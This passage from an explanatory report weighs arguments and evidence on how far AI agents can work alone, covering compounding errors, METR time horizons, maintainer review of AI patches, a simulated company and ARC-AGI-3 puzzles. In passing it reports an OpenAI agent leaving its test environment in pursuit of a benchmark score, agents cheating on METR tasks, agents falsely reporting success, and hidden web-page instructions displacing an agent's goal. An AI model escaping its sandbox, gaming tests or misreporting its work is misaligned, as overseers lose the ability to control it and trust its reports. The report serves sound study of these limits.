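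Claims based on probes alone are even weaker. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme becomes easier to decode at the line break as models grow. In the Gemma-3 family, a probe's advantage at the line break over the next position rises from 11 to 38 percentage points. But as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out, information about later words may be present because it helps with the current word. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that findings in this field often fail to carry over to other settings. Anthropic also says that its own method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that people need hours to understand the result for a few dozen words.

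The parrot argument contains two claims. The first is Bender and colleagues' denial that a language model's text is based on any model of the world. This claim is empirical, and the board-game experiments contradict it for small, simple worlds. The second is their denial that the text expresses communicative intent, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This claim follows from their account of meaning, and no experiment on a network's features would refute it. It also implies little about what the system can do, since a program that finds a correct proof is useful whether or not it meant anything by it.

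Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a more practical objection. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that a world model must predict what will happen if the system takes a particular action, and that learning one requires video, sensor readings and other data besides text. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) adds that such models take the action as an explicit input, which suits them to questions about what would happen if one thing changed. It also acknowledges that a world model trained only by watching can learn false correlations, so the training data matter as well as the design. Coding agents do get data about the results of their own actions, because during reinforcement learning they run commands and are rewarded according to the outcome. This weakens LeCun's objection for software, but the objection still mostly holds for physical settings such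 as kitchens and roads, where trial and error is slow and expensive.

### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument concerns long outputs. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially as n grows. His slide adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

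The same formula applies to the steps of an agent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Whether these assumptions hold is an empirical question.

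Suppose that after every step a check catches a share d of the failures and allows one retry, which succeeds as often as the first attempt. With p as the chance that an attempt succeeds, a step now succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × p

For p = 0.99 and d = 0.9 this is 0.9989, and 100 such steps all succeed about 90% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the quality of the check, assuming the check never rejects correct work.

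| Failures the check catches | Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 0.99495 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.99891 | 90% | 34% |
| All | 0.99990 | 99% | 90% |

The decline is still exponential, so LeCun is right that errors eventually make failure almost certain. But the check lets an agent take many more steps before that happens. Extra retries add very little. With a check that catches 90% of failures, unlimited retries raise the 100-step success rate by less than one percentage point, because the remaining failures are the ones the check misses.

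Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took error correction to an extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model produced a single move, from just the information needed for that move. The system discarded answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting, and sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by k votes. If a single sample is right with probability p, and there is one rival answer, the vote is right with probability

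p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without a mistake, and a lead of four would give about 99%. The real system finished without errors, using relatively small models.

The result refutes the claim that a language model cannot take part in a very long exact process. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended work, because Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance, every step had one short answer that software could compare, and the correct answer was more likely than any other. If a model misunderstands a task the same way every time, voting selects the wrong answer.

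LeCun's other two assumptions also fail, though not always in the agent's favour. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model had to look up the number for a given word and add it to a running total. The prompt contained both the plan and the knowledge, so the models could fail only in execution. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but without written reasoning, the best in one group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

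The error rate also rose during a run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a model had in its context, the more new ones it made, and larger models were no less prone to this. A system trained to continue text tends to follow errors with more errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

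Agents may not fail gradually on longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes independent compounding of errors at each step as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. In one of its examples, models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

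Coding suits agents because checks are quick and easy to run and mistakes can usually be reversed. A compiler rejects many errors within seconds, tests catch others, and version control can restore the earlier files. An agent negotiating a contract gets no comparable signal, and it can't withdraw an email that the other side has read. Even in code, d is well below 1. The survey cites an inspection of patches that passed a widely used benchmark of real software issues, which found that 31% passed only because the tests were too weak. When an agent writes its own tests, a single misreading of the request can make both the code and the tests wrong.

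There is also a more hopeful way to read LeCun's formula. Sinha and colleagues solve it for the number of steps a model completes with a given probability of success s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. This may partly explain why measured time horizons have grown so quickly.

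### Fixed depth and written reasoning

LeCun also objects in his slides that a language model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. A single pass does take the same number of steps however hard the question is.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews results on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Essentially all of these results show that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided the circuit can grow wider. Adding a list of numbers is in this class. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is outside it, because each swap acts on the result of the one before.

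Chain of thought, or written reasoning, removes the restriction. In the proofs, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes down the machine's current state and its latest change to the tape, and the next pass uses these tokens to compute the next step. With no limit on the number of tokens, the transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can.

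The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it writes while reasoning. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer gains little if the number of reasoning steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including the cups. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a further result, that a transformer with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a transformer needs at most on the order of r tokens to solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in r steps. It also shows that a transformer writing r tokens on an input of length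 n can do no more than a Turing machine running for about r² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as the 2023 paper notes about its own results. Whether real models use written reasoning well is therefore another empirical question.

Sinha and colleagues measured the difference with their running-total task. This time they asked for many additions in a single reply and recorded the longest list a model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, failed when given a handful of additions. R1, a version of it trained to reason, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

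A fixed-depth network could in theory sum a list in parallel, so the theorem doesn't explain why these models, the newest of which are from 2025, failed after so few additions. They had learned to do much less in one pass than their depth allows. Written reasoning still helped, presumably because it splits a long calculation into many short, familiar ones.

With tools, a coding agent could go further by writing a few lines of Python to do the sum, which would work for far more than 2,176 numbers. The network's fixed depth then limits only how much the model can work out between one token or tool call and the next. The remaining limits are practical. Reasoning takes time and money, and it fills a context window of limited size, so an agent on a long task has to store intermediate results in files and find them again.

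### Fixed weights and learning from experience

Developers normally keep a commercial agent's weights fixed while it works, but they could choose otherwise. Even with fixed weights, an agent could learn from experience if learning doesn't require changing them.

Models and agents can clearly learn within a run. A model can pick up a new notation from examples in its prompt, and an agent whose command fails can avoid repeating it an hour later. The difficulty is making this learning last beyond the run.

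The simplest way for an agent to learn from its work is to save notes for later runs. Some systems also save whole procedures for reuse. The weak point, according to *The Horizon Gap*, is that the agent has to judge which of its past attempts succeeded. Saving failures that look like successes makes later work worse, so this kind of learning, like long runs, depends on reliable checks. Many developers say their agents get better at the next task because they did the previous one, but the survey found fewer than a dozen papers that test this. Notes are also a poor substitute for practice. A person can read a page about debugging a particular system and still be much slower than someone who has done it for a year.

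Retraining changes the weights, and companies do it with every new model. An agent's logged successes can become training data for its successor, so the line of models learns from experience even though no single version does. This takes weeks or months, and the company decides what the successor learns. General retraining is unlikely to teach a model the habits of one office, which an employee picks up by working there.

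Updating a model continually, while people are using it, is harder because of catastrophic forgetting. The same weights support many abilities, so an adjustment that improves one can damage others. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger, and describes two common remedies. One is rehearsal, which mixes older examples or experiences into the new training. The other restricts the update to a low-rank change, meaning one that two much smaller matrices can express, which limits both the damage and how much the model can learn. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank-8 update adjusts 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

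CLaaS is a system that learns during deployment. It collects feedback on what the model did, stores past experiences, and uses them for further reinforcement learning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) draws on related work about why reinforcement learning of this kind causes less forgetting than training on fixed examples. The basic technique therefore exists, but researchers have yet to demonstrate a general agent that works for months and keeps getting better at its particular job without losing anything important.

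Part of the obstacle is institutional. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of its certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights, so an update invalidates them. The paper proposes limiting learning to changes that don't alter the released file. Its argument has eight steps, of which one is proved, six are supported by measurements and the last is still open. If the paper is right, developers may keep weights fixed even after the technical problem becomes manageable, because customers want a system that keeps behaving as it did when they tested it.

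Of the four arguments, this one has held up best. Ordinary software can greatly reduce the limits imposed by errors and fixed depth, but no harness yet lets an agent develop, over a year of work, the kind of skill a person would.

### Whether a goal in a prompt is really a goal

Even an agent that overcame all these limits might still be a tool, if having a goal requires more than following a sentence in a prompt. On the functional view that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended for both animals and machines, the right pattern of behaviour is enough. A system has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps people predict what it will do. A thermostat barely has a goal in this sense, because it responds in only one way to one kind of deviation. A coding agent that finds a test file missing may search for it under another name, recreate it or ask the user, and the easiest way to predict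 all three is to assume it is trying to get the tests to pass. The OpenAI agent that left its test environment in July 2026 is an uncomfortable example, because it pursued a benchmark score by a route nobody had assigned to it.

Critics argue that an agent's goal should be built into the system. In the architecture LeCun proposes, a separate component measures how far a predicted state of the world is from the objective, and the system searches for actions that bring it closer. Other objectives, which nothing can change during a run, act as guardrails. A language-model agent has no such component, and its goal is one passage of text among many. Because a summary may drop that passage or an instruction hidden in a web page may displace it, the agent hardly seems to have a goal in the way a person does.

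Bender and colleagues would object even to a system with more stable aims. They distinguish intent from control over a model's output, and suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of that output. When an agent wrongly reports that all tests pass, its developer and user are accountable for the error.

The functional view is enough for predicting what an agent will do, and accountability is a legal and moral matter that no measurement of behaviour decides. Researchers could answer a separate question, which is whether an agent has a goal in the sense that Hanna and Ameisen give to a plan. They count something as a plan only if an internal representation of the result both brings that result about and shapes the steps before it. By that standard, a coding agent would have a goal if it contained a representation of the finished program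 that guided its edits over several hours, rather than responding afresh to the text in front of it at every pass. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments test planning only a few words ahead, and nobody has yet traced such a representation through a long task.

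## Tests of software work

Researchers can measure which tasks an agent completes without knowing whether the model internally represents its goal. In software, the best-known measure is the time horizon, from the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they get right.

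### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the original suite had 170 tasks: 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks in software, machine learning and security that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the long tasks, writing software that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

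To get such times, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that took one engineer two hours and another eight counts as four hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

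P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its probability of success is 50%), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β × (log₂16 − log₂3) must equal ln 4. That gives β = 1.386 / 2.415, or about 0.57. The curve predicts that the agent will complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 24% of 64-hour tasks.

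If this shallow curve holds for very short tasks, the same agent has a 99% horizon of less than four minutes. It would then fail more than one in a hundred tasks that take a person four minutes, even though it can do half of those that take two working days. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's reliability can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

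### Growth since 2019

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. The estimates for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a 228-task revision that METR released in January 2026. The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 come from the older suite and appear in emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

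| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
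| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the horizon doubled about 6.7 times in four years, or roughly once every seven months. METR's revised estimate is one doubling every 131 days for models released from 2023 on, and every 89 days for those released from 2024 on. METR's older task suite gave 165 and 109 days, so the size of the speed-up depends partly on which tasks are included.

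On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The latest figures in the table are also the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and few are left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated.

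With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR corrected it in March, so the table's figures up to Opus 4.5 may be somewhat high. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The chart is therefore useful for comparisons across years, but it can't reliably rank models released a few months apart.

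METR has since added harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

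### Doubts about the human times

Witkin thinks the graph can't be fixed, mainly because of how METR timed people. METR's staff recruited most of the engineers through their own professional networks, and the original study had only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so most participants could earn more by working slowly. Participants were also new to the material, and on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

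METR reports in an appendix that its staff solved issues from its own codebase 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did. If that ratio held for all the tasks, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours of work for someone who knows the code. METR accepts that people who know the code are faster, and describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. So the horizon is a reasonable guide for a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer, but a much weaker one for deciding whether to replace the engineer who maintains a system.

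Other errors make the horizons too short. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

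If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, the horizons would all be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with the length of the task, because anyone can do a simple task in a few minutes, while a specialist might finish a "long" one in a fraction of the contractors' time. If so, true horizons are growing more slowly than the chart suggests. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, and the timings come mostly from people new to the code, so part of Witkin's objection stands. It is a serious objection to the estimated horizon lengths, but a weaker one to the claim of rapid growth.

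The time a task takes a person also doesn't convert evenly into difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does, and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the speed-up after 2023 but can't explain all of it. Well above that range, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in a year, doubling about every three months.

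### Clean tasks, known answers and cheating

METR's tasks are tidier than most software work. Kwa and colleagues list five differences: software scores the result, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely limited, single mistakes seldom matter much, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They also rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and no model they tested completed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this finding should have been the main result. The models tested are now nearly two years old, but the problem remains, and METR reports that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

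Witkin matched 35 groups of METR's tasks to their descriptions and found that 11 had published solutions. For another 10, the tasks were public but the solutions were not. A model that saw this material in training could succeed partly from memory, which would raise its score on some tasks and not others.

Agents can also cheat on these tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases that an AI reviewer detected in GPT-5's written reasoning during METR's evaluation of the model. METR now searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it finalizes the scores. Any cheating they miss counts as success and lengthens the measured time horizon.

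### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Passing a test is a lower standard than producing code that a project would use. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely cited coding benchmarks, consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. For each issue, the agent gets the project's code and a description of the issue and writes a patch, which is checked by tests. Leading models solved 40% to 52% of the issues in early 2025.

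For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked four active software maintainers whether they would accept AI-written changes. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes covering 95 issues, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written a change, and they either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

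Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests were still not fit to merge. Across all attempts, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

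Some rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or didn't fix the reported problem even though the tests passed. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

To check whether its standard was too strict, METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The gap hardly shrank. METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid fixes. The 31 changes that failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one of those issues.

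It is much less clear whether the gap is widening. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code and resubmit it. METR therefore doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run their normal automatic checks, and they might have recognised some of the old human fixes. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Most of the issues were small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

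The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so "half" may not describe agents in late 2026. The distinction between code that passes tests and code that is usable will probably still matter after that figure is out of date. METR suggests that this distinction makes it less surprising that developers in its early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI.

### Program size and code understanding

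Size alone does not prevent current agents from completing a programming task. In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. Copying an existing program suits agents unusually well because the original defines what the new version should do.

In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (October 2026), Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel tested the effect of task size under controlled conditions. They generated artificial programs made of functions that call one another, then asked for edits such as deleting unused functions or passing a new value through a chain of calls. They created 6,840 tasks by varying one quantity at a time from 5 to 200: the number of functions to edit, functions to leave alone, steps of computation to trace,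 or instructions to follow. Eight models without tools had to rewrite the program in a single reply, while six agents could run commands through GitHub Copilot's harness.

The models without tools got worse as the tasks grew. The agents stayed close to perfect on three of the four measures because they wrote short scripts to search the code, make the edits or run the computation. On tasks above size 100, the small GPT-5.4 Mini with tools did better than the much stronger GPT-5.5 without them. On the fourth measure, following instructions, every agent except the one running Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when given 200 of them, probably because no simple script can carry out 200 different requests.

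Balepur and colleagues then designed a task that is hard to automate with a script. Two blocks of code do nearly the same calculation, and the agent has to move everything they share into a common block, leaving only the lines that really differ. Matching lines may look different because the researchers renamed variables, reordered or split lines, and rewrote expressions, such as changing 3a to a + a + a. As the blocks grew from 5 lines to 200, the agents' accuracy fell sharply. They spent far more effort reading and analysing the code, while the amount of editing stayed small.

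More than 90% of the solutions still calculated the right results. Most failures occurred because the agent didn't recognise shared lines as equivalent and left them in the separate blocks. This code would pass an ordinary test, but a maintainer might well reject it for the duplication. Renamed variables caused more trouble than any other disguise, so the agents probably rely heavily on names to work out what code does.

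The evidence from real projects is weaker. Balepur and colleagues also studied records of agents working on SWE-bench Verified. Success had a correlation of −0.20 with the number of times an agent read or analysed code and −0.16 with the number of lines it edited. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them is small. The controlled experiment provides stronger evidence, though its programs consist of random arithmetic and lack the meaningful structure that might help an agent in a real project.

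### How far agents can work alone in software

Leading agents can now complete, without human help, about half of the well-specified software tasks that would take a capable newcomer a day or two. No earlier programming tool came close. Even if METR's figures for how long the tasks take people were ten times too high, the agents would still be completing tasks that take a person more than an hour and a half, and finding and correcting many of their own mistakes.

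But people do much of the work before the clock starts. In the payment task, somebody had already settled the rules, written 3,000 words of instructions and built a program to score the answer. None of this counts towards the horizon, and it may be much of the job in an ordinary project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports results on the company's real research tasks, which are less tidy. Agents succeeded at 46% of those that would take a person only two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites such figures as evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work.

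One task in METR's November update asked models to design new evaluations of AI, with no test they could use to check their progress. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. A person who designs evaluations has to decide what is worth measuring and notice when a test can be passed for the wrong reason. Coding agents mostly still depend on people for both, so how long they can usefully work alone depends on how well someone has specified the job and how good the tests are.

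## Tests outside software

Agents do well in software partly because instructions can be exact and tests catch many mistakes. The label "just coding tools" is too narrow if they can also use code to schedule a factory's production or learn an unfamiliar game about as well as they fix bugs. So far, their results vary enormously from one kind of work to another.

### How far coding skill might carry over

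Coding is arguably a general skill, because most office work already passes through software. Ivanov and colleagues point out that knowledge workers spend their days in business applications, browsers, spreadsheets and databases, all of which an agent can operate by writing its own scripts. An older banking agent might have had four ready-made functions, to read a balance and to deposit, withdraw and transfer money. A coding agent writes the functions it needs, installs missing packages and uses error messages to correct its mistakes. People already use coding agents to prepare taxes and organise notes, and Anthropic has renamed its Claude Code developer kit the "Agent SDK".

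Code may also help models reason about subjects other than programming. Ivanov and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding code to the pretraining data raised scores on natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2%. In another, agents that acted by writing Python had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that filled in fixed tool requests.

Agents can also use programs through the screen, as people do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

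According to the counter-argument, agents can operate the software, but that is not the hard part. An agent can open a payroll system, but no test fails when it makes a poor decision there. Developers can train agents by reinforcement learning on millions of coding attempts but not on millions of hiring decisions, whose results take months to appear. If this argument is right, agents should do well wherever feedback is quick and reliable, whether or not the task involves code, and badly where it is slow or missing.

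### A simulated company

An April 2026 study by Ivanov and colleagues tests both arguments in a fictional company that runs on Odoo, a business-management program with modules for sales, stock, manufacturing, purchasing and staff. In one task, a customer wants 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another wants 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The agent has to decide which chairs to take from stock and which to manufacture, order any parts it needs, keep a gross margin of at least 25%, and enter everything in the system. A separate program then compares the company's database with the correct final state and scores whether the agent met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked the records to each other and followed the company's rules.

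Ivanov and colleagues ran 20 such scenarios with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet handled the easy ones reliably. On the medium ones, the agents tended to find workable plans that cost more than necessary, and on the hardest they broke the constraints. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Sonnet's, but it made more errors when calling Odoo's functions and scored lower overall. Planning well and writing correct code were therefore partly separate skills.

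The agent that picked out American suppliers by their names had understood the rule but coded it badly. Other failures began before any code ran. An agent told to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage assumed they must be in a fridge. It searched for a storage location called "Fridge", found nothing, and concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away. Another agent ignored a rule that an employee's days off should be consecutive.

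The agent reported success in nearly every case. Odoo returns an error for a misspelled field name but accepts a wasteful order, so the agents received plenty of feedback on their code and almost none on their decisions. We would expect this if the counter-argument is right. But both models date from 2025, and the hardest scenarios had so many constraints that people would also have struggled without a computer, so the study is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often current agents fail.

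### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite combination, with no instructions but quick feedback. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests and contests. The player sees a grid and a few possible actions, and must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

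The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level it is

score = min(1, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Thinking between moves costs nothing. If the person needed 10 actions and the agent 20, the agent scores 25%, and if it needed 100, it scores 1%. A middling score therefore doesn't necessarily mean unsolved games. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%.

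The early failures involved reasoning errors as well as inefficiency. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs from May 2026. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

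The scores then rose very quickly. The December figures in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
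| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves.

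Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its result with its performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less over its predecessor. On a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but it doesn't establish what data Anthropic used.

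In June and July 2026, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to test whether agents play better if they have to turn their theory of a game into a program. Such a program can try out moves without spending any in the real game. Rodionov compared four versions of the agent:

- One kept a written description of how the game seemed to work.
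- One also had to maintain a program that simulated the game.
- One had to maintain the program and simplify it repeatedly, replacing special cases with general rules.
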